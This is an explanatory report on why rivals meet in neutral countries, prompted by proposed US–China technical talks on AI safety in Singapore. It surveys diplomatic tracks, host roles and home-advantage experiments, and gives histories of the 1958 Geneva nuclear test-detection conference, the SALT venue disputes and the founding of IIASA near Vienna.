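# Singapore and other neutral venues for US–China technical talks on AI

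## What a neutral host does and why rivals use one

Governments that distrust each other often meet in a neutral country. American and Soviet negotiators often met in Geneva and Vienna during the Cold War, and people who would like American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI safety regularly suggest Singapore. These technical talks would cover how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities, prevent its theft, and keep it under control once it is running. The specialists could discuss much of this by video call, and none of it depends on location, which raises the question of why the venue matters.

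What a neutral host does depends partly on who is meeting. Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. In Track 1.5, as the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, describes it, officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts. Track 2, also written Track II, excludes serving officials, and academics, company researchers and former officials speak for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives a Chinese–American example of Track 1.5 in its guide *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*. From 2004 to 2019, two American research institutes in succession ran a dialogue on nuclear strategy that brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers.

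Unofficial talks are not binding, but USIP's staff say that they let officials try out ideas without fear that their comments will become public, and that they may continue when official talks break down. The staff add that unofficial talks work best with some connection to formal policy, so that somebody carries the ideas back to a ministry. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began unofficially (Track 2) and ended in an official (Track 1) agreement in 1993.

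The venue matters for different reasons on each track. Ministers worry about flags, seating and which side travelled to the other. A university researcher on Track II is more likely to worry about getting a visa and what her employer or government will think of the trip.

### Three jobs for a third country

The host may supply only a venue and security. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in 1986 to discuss arms control, Iceland provided Höfði, a historic house, and the security around it. New Eastern Europe's *The Reykjavik Summit* (2017) explains that the meeting was to take place outside both countries and that Iceland lay conveniently between them.

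A host that offers good offices does more, since it works to bring the rivals together, though it proposes no terms. Norway did roughly this in 1993. Norwegian go-betweens found secluded houses for the Israelis and Palestinians, passed messages, and at first stayed out of the negotiating room. (By August the Norwegian foreign minister was relaying wording by telephone, so the role did not stay pure.)

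Mediation begins when the third party puts forward its own proposals or drafts. The United States mediated at Dayton, Ohio, in 1995, where Richard Holbrooke and his team pressed American drafts on the Balkan leaders until they agreed to a peace deal for Bosnia.

These terms are used more loosely than the cases above suggest. *Mediation, International Law*, an encyclopedia entry, makes much the same distinction. It says a mediator joins the discussions and may suggest solutions, while a state lending its good offices need not take part. But *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority*, from the United Nations University (UNU-CPR), finds no single internationally recognised definition of good offices. The Center on International Cooperation (2010) calls them "long established but poorly defined" and notes that the UN Charter never mentions them. The UN's definition of mediation, quoted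 in United Nations University's *International Mediation* (2017), covers any third party that helps consenting parties develop an agreement, which would include much of what others call good offices. In a technical dialogue, the practical way to tell mediation from good offices is to check whether the host writes any of the text.

A host doesn't have to be legally neutral to do any of these jobs. Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to keep out of wars and military alliances. The European powers recognised Switzerland's in 1815. Austria adopted its own in October 1955, in a constitutional law that also bans foreign military bases. Singapore has made no such commitment. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and lets American forces use its bases. It can host the two powers only as long as both accept it.

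A host needs the consent of both rival governments at the time of the talks, and either can withdraw it. Legal neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for that consent. In 1986, Iceland was a founding member of NATO with an American naval air station at Keflavík, but New Eastern Europe reports that Reykjavik was still seen as the most neutral place available. Switzerland remained legally neutral when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, but Moscow said it was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Russia.

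### What the place can change

A neutral host lets rivals meet without either one visiting the other. Jeswald Salacuse, a former dean of the Fletcher School of diplomacy, observes in Tufts Magazine's *My Place or Yours?* that going to the other side's office has symbolic value because it shows how much the visitor wants a deal. A salesman may be glad to send that signal, but a government usually isn't when the other party is its main rival and newspapers at home will present the trip as a concession. Taking turns hosting solves the same problem more slowly, and Salacuse recommends it for parties who are building a relationship. The official US–China talks on AI have tried both approaches, meeting in Geneva in 2024 and in the two countries' own cities in 2026.

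The home side chooses and arranges the room, decides the seating, plans the dinners, and can call in an expert or consult a superior at short notice, all of which are on Salacuse's list. It also controls the wifi and the keys to the rooms, which probably matters more for AI than for most subjects because a visitor may have unpublished test results on a laptop. When the talks are in a third country, the neutral host has these powers instead of either rival.

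Both sides also have to be able to enter the host country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. Visa refusals also stop people of much lower rank, and for Track II meetings easy entry may be the most useful thing a host can offer. Americans can make short visits to Singapore without a visa, and since February 2024 Chinese citizens have been able to stay for up to 30 days without one.

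A host can also keep talks away from publicity. Gorbachev proposed that the 1986 Reykjavik meeting be less formal than the previous year's Geneva summit, to reduce the outside pressure that summits attract, and New Eastern Europe adds that the site was not to be a major city. The two sides announced it on 30 September, less than two weeks ahead. This only partly worked, because Reykjavik became the centre of the world's attention anyway. The Dayton talks were more secluded. The National Interest's *Get Foreign Policy Out of DC* recounts how Holbrooke, who believed that "every detail mattered" in the physical arrangements, chose an air force base that his team could close to the press and outsiders. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, compared it to being "locked up like a priest". But Dayton is in Ohio, and the Americans were the mediators. Any competent host can provide seclusion,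 including one of the rivals, so seclusion alone is a weak reason to meet in a third country.

Neutral ground may also reduce the political damage when talks fail. Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement, but neither had to return empty-handed from the other's capital. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Washington. The neutral setting plausibly made the failure easier to recover from, though one case can't show this. A quiet Track II workshop would probably benefit less than a summit, because participants don't have to explain the failure of a meeting that was never announced.

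### How large is home advantage?

The most direct evidence that location changes a negotiation comes from Brown and Baer's *Location in negotiation*, which reports three laboratory experiments that varied who "owned" the office where two people bargained. *Playing hardball in negotiations* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011) describes the set-up. A student playing the resident had 20 minutes to settle into a private office by choosing a chair and some posters, putting a name outside, writing a schedule on the board, logging in to the computer and taking the key. The visitor heard that the resident had the office for a data-entry job, and so believed the resident's claim to it was permanent. The two then negotiated the price of a pound of coffee.

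Residents clearly did better than visitors. Influence at Work's *Will having the home field advantage help you*, a consultancy's summary of the research, notes that resident buyers paid less and resident sellers got more. Brown and Baer also included a neutral condition, in which participants believed that the other student had no lasting claim to the office and had merely arrived slightly earlier. People in that condition did worse than residents and better than visitors. So owning the room seems to help and being a guest in it seems to hurt as well, which is the most relevant result for a neutral venue.

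In the second experiment, participants answered questions about their confidence before they bargained, and differences in confidence explained part of the gap. In the third, the researchers gave visitors a fake assessment that rated them as skilled negotiators. This boost to their confidence could eliminate the home advantage.

Baer put the size of the effect at 60 to 160 per cent more value for the home party than for the visitor. If the two are dividing a fixed sum, the resident gets roughly 62 to 72 per cent of it. That is a very large effect to get from some posters and a key, and it would be a mistake to apply the figure to diplomacy. The participants were students with one price to settle, and each gained only what the other lost. A state delegation arrives with instructions and months of preparation, and it answers to people who are not in the room. Its members should also be less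 easily unnerved by someone else's office, and the third experiment suggests that a confident visitor concedes little.

Technical talks on AI resemble the coffee bargain even less, because two specialists comparing ways to test a model for dangerous abilities may both benefit. Location might still matter if an uneasy guest asks fewer questions and volunteers less, but Brown and Baer measured prices, not candour. Their work makes it plausible that territory affects how people behave in talks, but it doesn't show how much neutral ground is worth to a foreign ministry.

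Home advantage is well established in sport but much less clear in diplomacy, according to the British scholar G. R. Berridge. His essay *Home or Away?* (2011) considers whether a state should negotiate through the foreign embassy in its own capital or through its own embassy abroad. He finds that foreign ministries always take the choice of venue seriously because it can affect the outcome, but that some states are as keen to negotiate abroad as others are to do it at home. Esentürk and Akyurt (2011), reviewing the book that contains the essay, *The Counter-Revolution in Diplomacy and Other Essays*, summarise his explanation as being that major powers generally prefer their own embassies, which they trust more and equip better, and weaker states usually have to go along with it.

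Berridge is writing about embassies, not third countries, but the pattern he describes suggests why the United States and China would find it harder than most pairs of states to agree on where to meet. Each is used to getting its way on where it does business, and neither is weak enough to have to give in.

Rivals also have to settle the venue early. Berridge's *Prenegotiations* (2022) lists venue among the procedural points that parties agree on in the "talks about talks", alongside secrecy, the format, the size and rank of the delegations, and the starting date. The parties can quarrel over any of these before substantive talks begin. Using a host that both sides have used before gives them one less point to argue about.

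### What both sides give up

When delegations meet in a third country, both lose advantages of being at home that can help the talks. Neither can fetch the engineer who ran a test or discuss a new idea with a superior over lunch. In Singapore, consulting colleagues at home is harder for the Americans. The city is in the same time zone as Beijing and 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a Chinese delegate can call the office with a question at midday, when it is 11 p.m. or midnight in Washington.

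Salacuse thinks a neutral site usually makes sense only when the parties don't need to learn more about each other, because a visit is a chance to learn about the other side. He suggests, for example, holding some of the talks with a building contractor at its office, to see whether the firm can do the job. He makes an exception for serious disputes, where it helps to be away from each side's supporters. Both considerations apply to technical talks between the United States and China, since their purpose is learning but the dispute in the background is serious. An American who wants to know how a Chinese laboratory tests its models would learn more by visiting the laboratory than by meeting in a Singapore hotel.

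Talks on neutral ground can also be spied on. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, the Austrian secret police had informants in nearly all the embassies, though they struggled with the British and French. Austria was a party to those talks, but a host that is not a party has a secret service too, and other countries' services will also be at work. In 2015 the security firm Kaspersky reported spyware at venues that had hosted the nuclear talks with Iran, and the Swiss and Austrian authorities opened investigations. A delegation in a third country has to guard against spying by the host, its rival and others, without the protection its own counter-intelligence service provides at home.

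Both sides come to depend on the host, which issues the visas, provides security and knows who cancelled. The host may have less reason than a rival to abuse that position, but it has dealings with both governments, and one of them may pressure it. Participants can protect themselves by rotating between countries or keeping a second host in reserve, though they then lose some of the convenience of a familiar venue.

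### Why small states offer

Hosting costs money and carries some risk of embarrassment, yet small countries volunteer for it, most obviously because it raises their standing. New Eastern Europe describes the Icelandic public's excitement in 1986 at suddenly having the world's attention. Places known for hosting also tend to be considered again. In March 2018, when Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un needed somewhere to meet, PBS's *Search is on for the best summit site for Trump, Kim* (2018) reported an offer of help from Sweden and listed "neutral Geneva" among the options almost as a matter of course.

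Access probably matters more to the officials who do the work. A host's ministers get time with both delegations, and its diplomats hear early what each side cares about. If the subject is technical, its scientists may also be able to join the talks, an opportunity a small country would struggle to get by asking.

Small trading states also have an interest in calm between larger powers. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, and a rupture between the United States and China would hurt it badly whoever was to blame. Singapore can't prevent a rupture with force or money, so providing a venue and people who know how to run talks is among the few things it can do.

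The Center on International Cooperation observes that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey attract certain parties to conflicts because of their Islamic credentials, in places where the United Nations would be less welcome. Those credentials matter little to Washington and Beijing, which would want easy entry, competent security, and a host government that neither suspects of working for the other.

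## Geneva, 1958: American and Soviet scientists on detecting nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the two Cold War blocs met in Geneva for seven weeks to determine whether a country could secretly violate a ban on nuclear tests. Their meeting, the Conference of Experts, is the closest early precedent for the proposed AI talks in Singapore because it brought specialists from rival powers to a third country to discuss a technical question that touched on military secrets. The scientists reached an agreement, but it had broken down by the end of 1959.

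### From letters to a meeting

For a decade, Washington had wanted a working control system before making any political commitment to a ban, while Moscow had wanted the commitment first. On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet announced that the USSR would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Soviets had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick, but on 8 April he proposed that technical experts from both sides meet.

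Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused at first, arguing that ending tests was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower tried again on 28 April, writing that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev accepted on 9 May. The Soviets took Eisenhower's sentence to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would deal with the formalities, while the Americans thought it meant the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

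Richards and Zavales don't explain why the two sides chose Geneva, but it was an obvious candidate. The United Nations had its European headquarters there, and the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had held a summit there in 1955. The experts met on UN premises, although the UN did not sponsor the conference. Switzerland hosted the talks but took no part in them.

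The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent a delegation, but Herbert Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for his CIA colleagues, that the three smaller allies only presented papers the Soviets had apparently written. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes an American panel that reflected the divisions in Washington. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and James Fisk, the chairman, was considered neutral. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet side.

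Fedorov's delegation also included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat. The US State Department sent three fairly junior observers. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had told reporters in June that the experts would treat detection "as a purely scientific technical matter" and that he expected them to need no political guidance.

The experts' mandate was limited to studying how to detect violations of "a Possible Agreement", the cautious wording of the conference's official title. The Soviets spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western team refused. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, presumably to get instructions, then dropped the demand. Technical discussion began on 4 July.

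### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the open is hard to hide. It sends a pressure wave through the air, gives off a pulse of radio energy and scatters radioactive debris. Only the debris is conclusive proof that the explosion was nuclear. Instruments can pick up the sound of an explosion in the ocean from 10,000 kilometres away. The experts agreed on most of this fairly quickly.

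A bomb that goes off deep underground produces none of these signals if the rock contains the debris. It does shake the ground, and seismographs far away can record the shaking, but they also record earthquakes. So there are two separate problems, detecting that something happened and identifying what it was. The existing American network could solve only the first of them. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, told the National Security Council that it could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with near certainty but could not identify them as nuclear. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15.)

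In 1958 the accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. A clear downward start means an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at a distant station should first move up when the fastest wave, the P-wave, arrives. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing outwards in some directions and pulling inwards in others, so the ground should first move down at at least some stations.

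The method requires stations that can record the beginning of the wave. The ground is never still, and its background tremor hides the first movement from a small event. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten earthquakes a day, or more than 3,500 a year, produce waves similar in size to Rainier's.

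### The monitoring system

The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the standard early history of the negotiations, describe three proposals:

| Proposal | Control posts | Underground events it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet (Fedorov) | 100–110 | 90% at 20 kilotons, 50% at 5, 5% at 1 (Western estimate) |
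| American (Harold Brown and Richard Latter) | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British (William Penney) | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% of land earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

Fedorov's spacing suited the detection of explosions in the air, and he relied on existing seismic stations to help detect the rest. The West objected that a government could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in its own seismographs, so that they recorded upward motion as downward. Brown and Latter, two young American physicists, required five stations to record a clear first motion, which led to a total number of stations that Fedorov made clear he would not accept. Penney, who led the British scientists, kept the Western method but settled for identifying larger explosions.

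The conference adopted a system based on Penney's. The posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, 1,700 in quieter continental areas and up to 3,500 in the oceans, with about 60 on islands. Each would have about 30 specialists plus support staff. Scoville estimated that 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory, so Moscow would have to accept a large number of foreigners there.

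The ban would cover explosions of every size, but below the 5-kiloton threshold the monitors could no longer identify most earthquakes. Even above it, about a tenth would remain unexplained, and inspectors would have to look into them. The experts put their number at 20 a year (the Soviet estimate) to 100 (the American one), which implies between 200 and 1,000 land earthquakes above the threshold each year.

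Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* estimates two to eight suspicious events a month. An inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time, because the instruments could not locate the event more precisely. It would look for fresh tunnels or signs of a test crew, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. With a threshold of 1 kiloton and the same posts, there would probably have been thousands of unexplained events. Scoville therefore suggested random checks on smaller events to deter cheating.

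### What the two sides conceded

The Soviets conceded more than the Americans had expected. In the discussion of sound waves, they first proposed detection ranges based on theory. Three Western scientists worked overnight on records from more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the actual ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft with minor changes. They later agreed that aircraft could collect debris over a country's territory if the planes belonged to that country and flew fixed routes with foreign observers on board. They also accepted the principle of on-site inspection.

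Before the conference, many American delegates had suspected the Soviets of wanting a weak detection system so that they could test in secret. Scoville came away believing the opposite, because the Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive to 1 kiloton when the West was ready to consider higher yields. His argument is good, though the Soviets wanted that sensitivity with far fewer posts than the West thought necessary.

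The report of 21 August concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. It left open who would decide on inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date if the Soviets did not resume theirs.

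### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before those negotiations began, the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. The seismic records suggested that Rainier had looked stronger than it was. If an explosion of a given yield produces a weaker signal, it resembles a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are much more common, so there are more events to confuse it with. The Americans also found first motion harder to read than they had assumed.

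On 5 January 1959, James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, informally told Tsarapkin that the system would now identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons instead of 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like 5-kiloton explosions, about thirty times the experts' estimate. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk assures senior officials that the new data are considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The Soviets would not discuss the new data, and Time magazine complained that they had embraced the 180-station system as if they had invented it.

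Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make a much weaker seismic signal, because the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of being crushed. He estimated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a 1-kiloton one. A White House panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. To address the wider problem of identifying tests, the panel suggested giving control posts 100 seismometers instead of 10, so they could detect first motion better, and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, which could identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events in earthquake zones. These changes would have put far more equipment on Soviet soil.

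The Soviets were outraged by the cavity theory and asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways around it. But the theory's proponents included the physicist Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban. He had presented a paper at the 1958 conference that purported to prove decoupling impossible, but in 1959 he helped Latter present the case for decoupling.

### The working group of 1959

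In November 1959 many of the same scientists returned to Geneva as Technical Working Group II. Fedorov wanted to protect the 1958 report, which he treated almost as a legal text. When his team objected that the American Benioff seismograph did not match the instrument the experts had specified, Fisk answered that no existing seismograph did.

The central quarrel was about how to turn a bomb's yield into a seismic magnitude. Barth gives the two formulas, in which M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten:

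- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. For 20 kilotons the results are nearly the same, at about 4.95 and 5.07. The formulas differ most for small explosions, which were the hardest to monitor. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each full step down the magnitude scale, so a gap of 0.55 means about three and a half times as many. So the Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test. The Soviets counted 7,400 at first, and 3,000 in their final report.

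Both formulas came from the same handful of explosions. The Soviets left out readings from stations about 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away because the structure of the Earth weakens the waves in this "shadow zone". Leaving them out also raised the magnitudes. The Americans insisted on using every reading, and one of their statisticians said his profession would look at the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way".

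The group broke up in December without a joint conclusion, and each delegation attached its own views to the report. Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Washington gave the American scientists broad terms of reference but did not instruct them to stress disagreement.

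Later evidence supported the Soviets' optimism. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s there were about zero earthquakes a year in the USSR and China that monitors could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion, compared with Romney's estimate of 100 to 500. The improvement came from seismologists' discovery in the early 1960s that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes with P-waves of the same size. First motion turned out to be very unreliable. The Soviets had wanted to use other methods as well in 1958, but the West had reasonably refused because nobody had yet proved one.

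### The 1963 treaty

The diplomats kept negotiating without an agreed technical basis. In early 1960 the two sides came close to banning all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, but they disagreed over inspections and how to handle the smaller explosions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both sides became more flexible. President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev offered 2 or 3.

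They never closed that gap. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in eleven days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty did not mention monitoring, because each side would rely on its own instruments. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Seismology was only part of the reason the limited treaty left out underground tests. The Soviets regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an extensive underground testing programme as a condition of supporting even the limited treaty. Better seismology in 1959 would have removed one argument against a full ban, but the opposition would probably have remained.

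### Did the scientists succeed where diplomats failed?

In 1958, many people hoped that scientists could agree where diplomats could not. The experts wrote their report in seven weeks, while the diplomats who took over in October argued about an agenda for three weeks and then gave up on having one. The sound-wave episode also shows that good data could move the Soviet delegation away from a position that suited its government.

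The same scientists failed to agree a year later, however, when they had more data. In 1958 they had data from only one underground explosion, so neither side could prove much, and they compromised fairly easily between 100 posts and 650. By late 1959 everyone knew that a higher count of earthquakes would mean either more inspectors in the Soviet Union or no treaty.

The evidence better supports a second reading, that the experts made political choices and presented them as technical ones. They could use science to estimate what 170 posts would identify, but not to decide whether a country should accept the risk of missing a 3-kiloton test. Jacobson and Stein found that the Americans had no instructions on the threshold, and that Fisk tried desperately to learn from Washington whether Penney's system was an acceptable risk but got no answer. He suggested that the report list all three systems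 with their limits, but Fedorov would accept only one. After the report recommended a single system, its 170 to 180 posts became the starting point for three years of diplomacy.

Some of the Western scientists seem not to have realised until August that they were setting terms for a treaty. The Soviets, who had Tsarapkin in the room, presumably knew. Scientists who set a threshold for dangerous abilities in an AI system would be making the same kind of choice, and would need to know beforehand whether their governments had authorised them to.

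By 1962, according to Jacobson and Stein, American policy-makers doubted that scientists could act apolitically in separate technical meetings and no longer wanted to hold them. The policy-makers' conclusion seems too strong, because the experts' work on explosions in the air and the sea held up well, and those were two of the three environments that the 1963 treaty covered.

### What Geneva contributed

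Neutral ground may have mattered at the start, since Scoville recalls doubts about whether the Soviets would come until the Western scientists arrived in Geneva. The length of the stay also helped. Much of the bargaining took place in informal sessions, one of which lasted from ten on a Saturday morning until after eight that evening. *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, written during the conference, mentions a dinner between Fisk and Fedorov. The Soviets could also take several weeks over the question of aircraft, apparently waiting for orders from Moscow, while the conference moved on to other subjects.

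The venue seems to have contributed little more than that. Another East–West meeting of experts, on preventing surprise attacks, opened in Geneva in November 1958 and ended after six weeks without results because the two sides could not agree on its purpose. The 1959 working group also failed there. The parties reached agreement on the treaty itself in Moscow, one of their own capitals, once both governments had decided that they wanted it. But they returned to Geneva to resume talks after each breakdown, and the negotiations that produced a text for a comprehensive ban in 1996 also took place there.

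## Vienna and Laxenburg: arms talks and a permanent East–West research institute

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate limits on their nuclear missiles and on defences against them, but they argued for months about where to meet. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then moved between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years. Meanwhile, Americans and Soviets were planning a research institute where their scientists could work together. They founded it in 1972 and put it in Laxenburg, a small town outside Vienna.

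### Helsinki or Vienna

In June 1969 William Rogers, the US secretary of state, told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Geneva was perhaps too busy with other business, and mentioned Vienna and Helsinki instead. Gerard Smith, who would lead the American delegation, wanted to reduce the "circus" around the arms talks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the choice. He then ranked Washington and Moscow first, followed by Vienna, Geneva and Helsinki.

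The Soviets picked Helsinki. Smith complained in his memoirs that it was "almost at Leningrad's back door", unfit for winter negotiation and home to many Soviet agents. Rogers felt that the Americans had to accept Helsinki because they had offered the Soviets a choice. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969), the Finnish foreign minister says Finland would be pleased to host if both powers wanted it.

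Dobrynin brought the formal proposal to the Oval Office in October, and President Nixon told him he preferred Vienna. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Dobrynin's reply that the site made little difference to Moscow and that the talks could begin in Helsinki and move to Vienna. In December, however, the Soviet delegation insisted on Helsinki for the next round too. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telephoned Dobrynin to remind him of what he had said, and Dobrynin promised to ask Moscow, according to the State Department's transcript of the call. The next round opened in Vienna in April 1970. *Time* reported that police had searched the city's sewers for bombs before Austria's foreign minister welcomed the two delegations to the Belvedere Palace.

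Alternating between cities gave each government its preferred city about half the time, so neither had to give in permanently, but it also meant moving two delegations every few months. When a second set of talks, SALT II, began in November 1972, the two sides chose to meet only in Geneva to reduce the administrative burden (Russian Life, 2007).

### The direct channel

Kissinger and Dobrynin also used their private line to negotiate the substance of the talks. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on a treaty limiting missile defences, along with some limits on offensive missiles. Kissinger and Dobrynin had worked out these terms in Washington, and Smith, who was negotiating in Vienna, learned of them only shortly before the announcement. In April 1972 Kissinger went secretly to Moscow to bargain over submarine missiles.

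The last differences were settled in Moscow in May 1972, at Nixon's summit, while Smith's delegation was still in Helsinki. Kissinger telephoned Smith for advice the night before the signing. In a *Backchannel Message* of 25 May, Smith answered that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in to Moscow exchanges" to give a firm opinion.

The delegations still did work that Kissinger and Dobrynin could not have done by telephone. Specialists needed many months to draft the definitions of a radar and an interceptor that a treaty on missile defence requires. But the two governments did not make their largest concessions in either neutral city. A better venue would not have helped the chief American expert at Geneva in 1958, who could not find out what Washington would accept, or Smith in 1972, who could not always find out what it had already offered.

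### The origins of the institute

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began as an American political project. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998), a history by a member of the institute's staff, traces it to the "bridge-building" policy that President Johnson's White House adopted in 1966. The policy used trade, travel and scientific exchange to encourage change in the Soviet bloc. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore creating an East–West research centre. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin.

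Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study how the parts of a large system, such as an electricity grid or a river basin, affect one another. Key people on both sides thought the Americans were ahead in it and the Soviets could learn from them. Bundy visited five European capitals in 1967 and circulated a report that argued for the centre on its scientific merits and left out the White House's political motives.

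The hardest problem was East Germany. The Soviet Union wanted it to take part, but the United States and West Germany did not recognise it as a state. When the planners met at the University of Sussex in June 1968, the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cancelled at the last moment because of a crisis over Berlin. The planners solved the problem by making the institute non-governmental, with academies and similar bodies as members. No government would then have to meet officially with East Germany, even though governments would supply nearly all the money.

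Raiffa, a Harvard professor who worked with Bundy and became the institute's first director, recalled that three things were decided on a walk in the woods near Moscow in 1969. The working language would be English, as Gvishiani had proposed. An American would be director, and a Soviet would chair the governing council. The institute would be in Britain.

### The competition to be host

The choice of Britain didn't last. By May 1970 Gvishiani's team was pressing for Vienna, and relations between London and Moscow froze after Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet officials in 1971. Italy, West Germany and France also made offers.

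The superpowers had swapped positions on Vienna since the SALT argument. The Soviets now favoured it because it was close, neutral and cheap, and rarely had strikes. The Americans objected that it lacked the libraries and colleagues that would attract good Western researchers. American academics whom Bundy's team surveyed in 1969 ranked it very low. Raiffa adds that some scientists, mainly Jewish, would not go to Austria because they perceived it as anti-Semitic. Vienna was equally neutral for arms talks and for a research institute, but a professor who has to move a family there may need more from the city than diplomats who stay for ten weeks.

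By October 1971 only France and Austria were left. France offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, full of historic rooms and tapestries, but Raiffa's group learned that it could not put up blackboards or install computers there. France withdrew the site as renovation estimates kept rising, then proposed building something new in Lyon or Marseille.

Tax was a larger obstacle. Austria could exempt the institute from taxes and customs under its own law, but France needed a treaty between governments to do so. Neither the United States nor West Germany would sign any treaty that included East Germany. The French suggested that Poland and Italy sign the treaty and the other countries benefit from it without signing. The United States agreed, but West Germany refused because it thought even that would imply recognition of East Germany. A few days before the decision, according to Raiffa,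 the French ambassador went to the White House to ask for more time to improve France's offer.

The site committee chose Laxenburg in a divided vote in September 1972. Representatives of twelve countries signed the charter in London the following month.

Austria's main contribution was the palace at Laxenburg, a former Habsburg summer residence. According to IIASA's history of the building, it was in disrepair after the Second World War and was completely renovated between 1972 and 1981. Austrian officials also helped Raiffa through the local bureaucracy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body already in Vienna, lent him offices and staff. The government promised the director an apartment but then found that it could not provide one. It offered tennis courts and a swimming pool instead, but withdrew them after Austrian universities complained. To compensate, it paid three years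 of membership dues from which it had been excused. Austria had joined the institute in 1973, so it also had a say on the council.

### The design

The twelve founders included the US National Academy of Sciences, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society. Seven came from the West or Japan and five from the Soviet bloc. Important decisions needed the support of three-quarters of the founders, which gave each bloc a veto. Raiffa remembered years of argument over the voting rules. He said that, as far as he knew, the council held only one real vote, on the location, and settled everything else by talking until nobody objected.

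The United States and the Soviet Union paid equal dues. *Science Diplomacy*, a presentation by Levien, the institute's second director, puts every other member's share at about a sixth of a superpower's, so with twelve members each superpower paid about 27 per cent of the total. East Germany insisted on paying the same as West Germany, and Bulgaria ended up paying as much as Japan.

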